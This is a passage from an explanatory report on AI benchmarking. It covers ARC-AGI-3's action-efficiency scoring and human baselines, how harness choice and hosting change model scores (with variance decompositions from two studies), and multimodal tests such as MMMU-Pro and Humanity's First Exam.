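Competition entries scored lower because they had to run on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in results released on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and the winner scored 91.25%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, test-takers have to find the evidence for the rules themselves, rather than getting it all at the start as they do in a grid puzzle. The Foundation built 135 small games for the benchmark: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option to select a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves.

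In the game cd82, for instance, one key rotates a container and another dips or pours paint. The player must reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. This requires discovering what the keys do, noticing the pattern, guessing that it is the target, and planning the moves. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned by then.

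The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI completes it in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. An AI scores 100% for the level if it also takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, since (10/20)² is 25%, and 4% if it takes 50. An AI that took only 8 would score 156%, but the score for a level is capped at 115%. (The equation in the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. But the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum.) Official runs stop at five times the human count, so an AI that would have needed 51 actions here scores 0%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

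Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that completes only the first two levels, taking twice the human number of actions on each, scores (1 × 25% + 2 × 25%)/15, or 5%. A further cap prevents an AI from making up for missing levels with speed on the others, so an AI that completes four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

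The Foundation squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give half marks to an AI that took twice as many actions as a person. How heavily to penalize extra actions is a choice, and it has a large effect on scores in the middle of the range. An AI that completed every level with 1.41 times the human number of actions would score about 50%.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The Foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Altogether, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. About ten people played each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation removed or reworked every game that too few people could finish, which is why the figure is "100%".

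This filter can let through games that most people can't finish. If only one person in ten could complete a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers complete it.

The Foundation published results for the 25 public games, which it says are easier than the private ones. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or about 42%. This differs from the average person's score because people who failed would still earn credit for the levels they completed, but it shows that an average score would be well below 100%.

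The efficiency baseline is also selective, because it counts only people who completed the level. The Foundation ranks them by number of actions and takes the median, or the slower of the middle two if there is an even number of people. At launch the baseline was even harder to match, because it was set by the second-best player. The Foundation changed this because on some levels one lucky early choice had produced an unusually short run. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that a strong player could make up for one poor level.

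A forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. The complaint about the human figure is fair, but the scoring rule explains less of the low AI scores. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only the first of seven levels, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04%. The first level carries 1/28 of the weight in a seven-level game, so matching human efficiency would have raised the score only to about 3.6%. Nearly all the missing points came from the six levels it never completed.

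### From below 1% to human efficiency

Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. After the change in baseline, the technical report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

To find out why, the Foundation examined 160 replays by those two models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The most frequent was learning what a key did without turning that knowledge into a rule for playing. In the game cd82, Opus had found the keys for rotating and painting by its sixth step, but it never worked out that it had to turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern.

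Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and used up its moves testing rules that didn't apply.

A model could complete a level without understanding it. In the game where Opus scored 2.04%, it thought that clicking teleported its character, which was wrong but happened to work on the first level. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on targets. Opus tended to settle on a false theory early and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others but didn't commit to it.

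These findings are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail. They come from the public games, and AI coding agents did much of the initial sorting before people checked it. GPT-5.5's explanations also came from a separate run, because the standard run had not returned its reasoning.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's July newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed the human efficiency baseline, using fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, though only in a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model that works out a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected models to keep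 needing far more exploration than people even after they could complete the games.

### One name, different scales

All three versions present unfamiliar rules, require little learned knowledge, keep the scored items hidden and include only items that some people have solved. Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, but the gaps between these percentages do not reliably show how much harder each version is.

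The first two scores are both the share of puzzles solved exactly, but as with other raw percentages, the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder the second test is. The third score combines levels completed with actions used, so a model that scored 50% on ARC-AGI-3 might have completed every game, whereas one that scored 50% on ARC-AGI-2 failed half the puzzles.

The human scores aren't comparable across versions either. The 98% on ARC-AGI-1 is one person's result, the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle, and the 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is the efficiency of the median successful player. Vahdati and colleagues nevertheless chart a "performance cliff" from one version to the next. Their figure of about 13% for ARC-AGI-3 comes from a 2025 preview with three hidden games, where a small network designed for that competition achieved it. General-purpose models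 scored below 1% on the full version months later. The chart therefore mixes changes in the test with changes in the kind of system tested.

### Whether the tests measure generality

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* claims that ARC-AGI is the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as learning as efficiently as humans. It argues that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI should reveal what AI still lacks. The tests are limited to core knowledge, so a model can't pass them by knowing more facts.

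The best evidence for this is the history of ARC-AGI-1. Its scores barely moved while language models grew 10,000-fold and improved on most other tests, then jumped when reasoning models appeared. Those models went on to be far more useful for programming and other long tasks. This was a success for the benchmark, but it is only one case. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

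*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a test built from a single type of puzzle may measure only a talent for that type. Beger and colleagues tested whether models could also use a puzzle's rule in other ways. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. On ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, five models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

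Some of that drop occurs simply because a model has to succeed at all five tasks, much as under the pass^5 rule. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning effort, and they did not give people the same five tasks. The models' wrong answers are more telling than the drop. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answer matched its own program only 21% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In most of these cases, then, the model had stated the right rule and failed to apply it, rather than consistently following a different one.

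The dispute over training is harder to settle, because only the developers know what they trained on. Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorizing them but doesn't stop a developer from generating millions of similar ones. Developers can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. In Chollet's terms, the model then gains its skill through experience with similar puzzles.

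The Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a passage in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. This strongly suggests that ARC data was in its training material. That is unsurprising, because the Foundation publishes a set of puzzles for training. The passage also doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice.

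ARC-AGI-3 was partly a response to this. The Foundation published only 25 games and made the private ones deliberately different from them. It keeps scores from the public games off its official leaderboard and tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark. It can enforce that exclusion when the preparation is in a harness, which it can inspect or leave out, but not when it is in a developer's private training data.

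Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, was the first test of how well this works. It scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. The Foundation attributed the gain to better reasoning and noted that the model had translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. The Decoder points to a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 was statistically level with two other models. It played well when a game used common mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

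Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. The evidence is suggestive, but one private benchmark can't establish what Anthropic did. Better reasoning and relevant practice may both have contributed.

Action efficiency counts only the experience a player gains inside a game, while Chollet's definition also covers the experience the player brings to it, so the measure doesn't resolve the question. A model that had practised on a million similar games could need very few actions in a new one. Many of the San Francisco testers had presumably played video games for years, too. Nobody has measured how much prior experience the models or the testers had.

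When GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation called it meaningful progress towards generalization but repeated that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". This is consistent with how the Foundation uses the tests. If people can easily learn something that an AI can't, the AI falls short of human learning in at least that respect. Once the AI succeeds, that evidence is gone, but other gaps may remain. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the Foundation accepts that they don't capture the complexity of the real world.

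It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Those tests will need a different kind of score because open-ended work has no fixed end, so a program can't count the actions taken to reach it, as it can in a game.

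## How the software around a model changes its score

On ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games, the best score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 62.7% in what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness and 99.9% in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness. The model, the games and the scoring rule were the same, and the main difference was what the model could remember from one move to the next.

### What each harness keeps between moves

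After each action, the harness sends the model a new request with the current screen. The model reasons about the screen in text that OpenAI hides from customers, then replies with its next action. In the Standard harness, the model loses this reasoning before the next request and keeps only the notes it wrote. Astra wrote its notes in shorthand. One note listed the order for extending and retracting the parts of a mechanism, and another recorded each control's position on the screen.

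The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. OpenAI's servers keep the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, a process called compaction replaces it with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
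| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

In the Standard harness, scores don't rise steadily with effort. Astra did twice as well with reasoning turned off as it did at low effort. Under ARC Prize's testing policy each score comes from a single run, so some of that gap may be luck. If each game simply counted as passed or failed, chance could account for a gap of about 16 points between two runs on 55 games, and this one is 17.7. (The policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of these cost more.)

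In the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly affected the score, though a model scoring 97% has little room to improve. Higher-effort runs cost less, perhaps because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) and took less than a third of the time.

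With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Even Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

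The Standard harness compares models from different companies using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

The second harness followed a disagreement in July 2026 over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 past screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping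 old messages, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The two scores came from different harnesses and different games. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games were evidently easier for it, though ARC Prize has described them as easier than the private games in one document and harder in another. OpenAI also ran Sol at maximum effort, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was time to run Opus 5 only at high effort. The claim that Sol was ahead therefore had little support.

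A worse mismatch followed in September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score near the top, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8% from the official harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did this. The comparison suggests a gain of 92 points. With Astra in the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large. ARC Prize's *Results* table makes the mistake easy to repeat because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without naming either harness.

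### Other conditions that change a score

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because the games are long and the model has to learn as it plays. But Epoch AI also found large harness effects in a broader review of testing conditions, published in December 2025 and based on its own experiments and developers' figures. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI later abandoned, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, by up to 15.

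The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, especially for open-weight models, which many companies offer. Epoch AI ran five of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found differences for every model. Besides the errors and cut-off replies mentioned earlier, it found that some hosts allowed shorter replies than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning effort setting didn't reach the model, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. Hosts also had more trouble with newer models, which testers most want to measure quickly.

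Epoch AI calls both the harness and the host the biggest factor. The harness probably matters more, since much of the host effect came from errors that Epoch AI normally fixes before it publishes a score. A tester can't fix a difference between two working harnesses this way, because neither is faulty.

The programming interface, the set of commands a tester's software uses to reach the model, usually has a smaller effect than the harness. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a customer service test. That is more than any harness effect Epoch AI found, but it is one company's figure for its own product. The interface and the harness are also hard to separate. For example, the two memory settings that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are features of OpenAI's newer interface.

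Prompt wording and temperature mattered least. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, a range about as wide as the variation Epoch AI saw when it repeated the test with the same code.

Some conditions are hard to place in this order. On tau-bench, a second model plays the customer, and changing that model can change the score considerably. The computer environment in which a model works usually has little effect unless it is broken or lets the model cheat. Environment problems can also reduce the number of problems tested. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble.

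### When the harness matters more than the model

A change of harness that moves a score by 15 points can easily outweigh the difference between two good models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that scores often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models. The paper limits this claim to long tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, and to frontier models of similar capability.

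Some of the evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when run in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Anthropic's Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for coding and 34% in a general one.

Another of their examples is weaker. They report that a search tool raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and a MiniMax model. If both models gained that much, they must have started about a tenth of a point apart, which is less than a model gains by solving one more of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

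The researchers also ran a controlled experiment with three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard: GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the full history of each attempt and did not retry when a tool failed. The improved harness summarized old steps, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after failures. The full harness also checked the model's work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

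To separate the influences, let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean, and it splits into three parts:

Var(B) = Var(model averages) + Var(harness averages) + Var(interaction)

A model's average is its mean score across all the harnesses, and a harness's average is its mean across all the models. The interaction is what remains when some models gain more than others from the same change of harness. Two of the models and two of the harnesses are enough to show how this works:

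| | Minimal harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 59.25% |
| Average | 53.75% | 64.5% | 59.125% |

GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points in the minimal harness, and GLM-5.1 leads by 2 in the full one. On average, GPT-5.4 scores 0.125 points above the overall mean of 59.125%, and GLM-5.1 scores 0.125 below it. Scores in the minimal harness average 5.375 points below the mean, and scores in the full one average 5.375 above. If those were the only influences, GPT-5.4 would score 59.125 + 0.125 − 5.375, or 53.875%, in the minimal harness. It scored 55%, and the 1.125-point difference is the interaction between model and harness. The other three scores differ from their predicted values by the same amount, either above or below.

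Squaring the three effects gives variances of about 0.02 for the model, 28.9 for the harness and 1.3 for the interaction. The harness accounts for 96% of the total, but the interaction reverses the ranking. If the full harness had added 10.75 points to both models, their order would have stayed the same. With two models and two harnesses, the order reverses only when the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here (1.125 against 0.125).

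A large harness effect is also dangerous because people compare scores from different harnesses. A table with GLM-5.1 in the full harness and GPT-5.4 in the minimal one would put GLM-5.1 ahead by 10.5 points, even though their average scores are almost equal.

In the same calculation on all nine combinations, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and their interaction for 10%. Zhang and colleagues instead average the variance between harnesses for each model (18.5) and the variance between models in each harness (2.4), and report a ratio of 7.8. The ratio was 8.7 in one run and 6.8 in the other, so luck within a run doesn't explain it.

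The choice of models and harnesses explains much of the ratio between harness variance and model variance, though. Picking three models with nearly equal scores keeps the variance between models small, and including a harness that doesn't retry failed commands makes the variance between harnesses large. Without that minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. The researchers don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they acknowledge that the result depends on which harnesses a tester includes.

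The ranking reversals could also easily disappear on a different 100 tasks, because the leads involved are small. The paper counts six reversals out of a possible nine. Three of them involve a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs, and the other three involve leads of 2 to 5 points.

Still, the logs from these runs suggest that the harness effect is real. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but ran out of their 50 steps, lost track of earlier evidence or broke something else in the program. The full harness caught failed edits and tests that hadn't run, so the models could correct them and make better use of the programming knowledge they already had.

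### A larger study with the opposite result

In September, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that the model matters more than the harness. They ran eight models three times on each of 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, at a cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran both in Terminus-2, a general harness that can use any developer's models, and in its own developer's harness: Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google.

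The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each AI model and each harness, after adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. The gap between the best and worst AI models was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst harnesses.

The two studies' results look further apart than they are because the studies used different measures. Zhang's 7.8 is a ratio of variances, which are calculated from squared differences. The Harbor study used ranges. By that measure, changing the harness in Zhang's experiment moved scores by 10 points on average and changing the model moved them by 3.5, a ratio of 2.9.

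The Harbor study also compared models of very different capability, from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to three frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4). The three frontier models were only 10.6 points apart, which is 1.2 times the harness range. The wider spread of models therefore explains most of the disagreement, but not all of it, because among these three the choice of model still affected scores slightly more than the choice of harness.

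Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. Many of Harbor's benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond and the AIME, are short question-and-answer tests that fall outside Zhang's claim. Harbor's four harnesses were also all working products, and none was as bare as Zhang's minimal harness.

The study's design could also hide some of the harness effect. The statistical model has no interaction term, so it can't show whether some models gain more than others from the same harness. Codex ran only with OpenAI's models, Claude Code only with Anthropic's and Gemini CLI only with Google's, so nobody can tell whether Codex is a better harness in general or just suits OpenAI's models. Adding up the estimated effects gives these average scores:

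| | Terminus-2 | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 64.6% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gap between first and third shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.4. OpenAI's models gained 8.7 points from their own harness, Anthropic's gained 4.2 and Google's gained half a point. These are averages for each company's models, so GPT-5.4's own gain may differ. GPT-5.4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points when both run in Terminus-2, but would lead by 3.7 if it ran in Codex and Opus 4.6 stayed in Terminus-2. Reasoning effort also complicates the comparison, because each model ran at its default setting, medium for GPT-5.4 and high for Opus 4.6.

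Both studies can therefore be right. The harness can't make a small model into a frontier model, but it can account for most or all of the difference between two frontier models, the comparison leaderboard readers usually care about.

Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index from the same tasks. It contains 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks and is cheap enough to run repeatedly. They kept only tasks that three leading models failed in at least two thirds of attempts, then had an AI model and human reviewers check them for faults. The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken, in some cases because of the surrounding software. For example, one audio benchmark's software replaced the recordings with transcripts but still scored the models on questions about the speaker's emotion or identity.

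Newer models took the finished test, and the results suggest that models do best in a harness built for them:

| Model | Score in Terminus-2 (cost of run) | Other harness | Score in other harness (cost of run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% ($155) | Codex | 28.0% ($178) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% ($293) | Claude Code | 20.7% ($269) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% ($89) | Gemini CLI | 13.4% ($74) |
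| GLM 5.2 | 9.8% ($52) | Claude Code | 8.5% ($205) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.5% ($33) | Claude Code | 6.1% ($191) |

The first three models gained from their own developers' software. GLM and Kimi ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. They scored slightly lower there than in Terminus-2 and cost about four to six times as much. The score differences are only one or two tasks out of 82 and may be due to chance, but the cost difference is too large for that. Terminus-2 has no built-in tools for images or the web, which limits some models on some tasks.

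### One harness, the best harness or every combination

A tester can run every model in the same harness. This approach requires the fewest runs, one set per model, and rules out the harness as an explanation for a gap in scores. Epoch AI considers a simple standard harness good enough for comparing models on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a fixed agent and token budgets.

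A ranking made with a fixed harness holds only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. One complaint in July was that ARC Prize had used OpenAI's models through an older style of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. A fixed harness can also make a model look much weaker than the product people use. Sol's ARC-AGI-3 results in July suggested that it could barely play simple games, but the same model could beat *Pokémon FireRed* in a different harness.

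Letting each developer use its best harness avoids that problem and gives customers a better idea of what they will get. But it takes more engineering work, makes results harder for outsiders to reproduce, and rewards developers for tuning the software to the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% in a game the harness's builders knew and 0% in one they didn't, because people had put the solution into the software.

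Chollet proposed a compromise in response to OpenAI's July results. Under it, developers may use general settings that are available to every customer and weren't made for the benchmark, but not a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark. He accepted that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost. The rule excludes the hand-built harness and allows OpenAI's memory features. Testers therefore can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better memory software, because each company's entry combines the two.

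Running every model in every harness can separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, time limits and grading. They also want testers to publish how many model rankings reverse when the harness changes, since an average can hide this. For testers who can't afford to run every combination, they propose a "harness card" that lists the tools, memory rules, retry rules and other settings behind a score. The card costs almost nothing, but readers can use it only to spot differences in settings, not to correct scores for them.

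The cost of running a grid of combinations depends mostly on the tasks. Running Zhang's nine combinations twice on 100 coding tasks cost $216 in total. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, one model in two harnesses at six effort levels, come to about $358,500 at list prices. Connecting agents to benchmarks also takes a lot of work. Harbor supports 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, and linking each pair separately would take at least 1,760 custom integrations. With Harbor's shared format, each agent and each benchmark needs only one, about 100 in all.

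Some combinations of model and harness can't be run. OpenAI's servers store Astra's hidden reasoning in a form that only OpenAI's models can use, so no other company's model can play ARC-AGI-3 in Astra's version of the Provider Adapter harness. Google's and Anthropic's models would need their own adapters, and the grid would then have the same gap as Harbor's, because each company's harness would run only that company's models.

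Harbor-Index cuts the cost of running a partial grid of models and harnesses to about $2,100 for nine models in two harnesses each. It saves money by using only 82 tasks, which makes the scores less precise. GPT-5.5 in Codex beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code by 7.3 points, but if their errors are independent, chance could produce a gap of up to 13 points.

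## Tests that combine images and reasoning

The harness also controls how a question is presented to a model, which matters most when part of the question is a picture. A multimodal model accepts more than one kind of input, usually text and images and sometimes sound or video. Benchmarks for these models typically pair a picture with a question, and a good score should mean that the model understood the picture and reasoned correctly about it. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the picture or reasoned incorrectly, and a model can sometimes get the right answer without the picture.

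### Answering without looking

MMMU is a benchmark of about 11,500 college-level questions with charts, maps, diagrams and other images. One question shows a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the labels of the five stages. Only one of the four options lists the stages in their usual biological order. Llama 3 70B, a model that can't process images, replied that it couldn't see the picture but correctly chose that option. Another question asks which group supported the Grange, an American farmers' organisation that appears in a cartoon. Anyone who knows some American history can answer "Western farmers" without the cartoon.

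In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a stricter version of MMMU in three steps. First, they gave the questions, without the images, to four text-only models ten times each. They dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time, and sampled 1,800 of the rest. Next, they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and removed 70 questions that were faulty or didn't need their image. Finally, they made a second copy of the test in which each question and its options appear only inside a screenshot or photo, so the model has to read them from the image. The official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version.

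OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 69.1% on the original MMMU. It scored 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with up to ten, and 49.7% on the screenshots. Adding options lowered its score by almost 11 points. If GPT-4o had known some answers and guessed at random on the rest, the drop would have been about 6 points. The larger drop suggests that it had been ruling out weak options, or that some of the new wrong answers were plausible enough to mislead it.

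These scores are more than two years old and are a poor guide to today's models, but they show how the format can affect a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 1 point on the ten-option version and trailed it by 1.7 points on the screenshot version. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis lists 1,730 questions in its own runs of MMMU-Pro, half the official total, so it presumably uses only one of the two versions. Its scores shouldn't be compared with official averages.

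The human score on MMMU-Pro, about 81% for a mid-level expert, is also less reliable than it looks because it is an estimate from people's answers to the original MMMU. Yue and colleagues assumed that people would do equally well with screenshots, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The filter also has a weakness, because it removed only the questions that four models from 2024 could answer without images. Newer models know more, so they can probably answer some of the remaining questions without images. A tester can easily check this by running each new model on the test with the images removed. If a model scores 80% with the images and 40% without them, at least half of its score doesn't depend on the images.

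### The ceiling and the floor

In November 2026, Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark whose questions are easy, unlike those in MMMU-Pro. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

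Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four close variants of one task. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 questions include an image, 228 are text only, and Google keeps 432 of the 544 private. Models answer each question in a single reply without tools, which removes most of the harness effects that complicate longer tests.

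*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) distinguishes what a model can do at its best, its ceiling, from what it does every time, its floor. It measures the ceiling with family pass@4, which gives credit for success within four attempts, and the floor with family pass^4, which requires correct answers to all four variants on all four attempts, 16 in total.

The 18 models tested included small, fast ones. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% on the ceiling measure. On the floor measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

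A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. At 97%, a model makes about 65 errors in 2,176 answers. If it fails 14% of the families, those errors fall in about 19 families, or three or four in each. Even in those families, the model typically gets 12 or 13 of the 16 answers right, so it can do the task, but not reliably.

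Floor scores also distinguish between models whose ceiling scores are nearly the same. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, floor scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, while ceiling scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, so by the ceiling measure the exam was already saturated when it was released. Floor scores are less precise than 544 questions might suggest, because they are calculated over only 136 question families. A score of 85.8% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so neighbouring models near the top may be tied.

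Reliability matters most when a model works unsupervised. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most jobs with many steps. At 97% per step, a job with 23 steps would succeed only about half the time, assuming any error ruins the job and the model never notices its mistakes. Agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Images appear in 58% of the questions, which explains some of this imbalance, but the error rate on those questions must still have been at least about twice the rate on text questions. Giving models more time to think also helped far less with images than with text.

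### Choosing questions that models had failed

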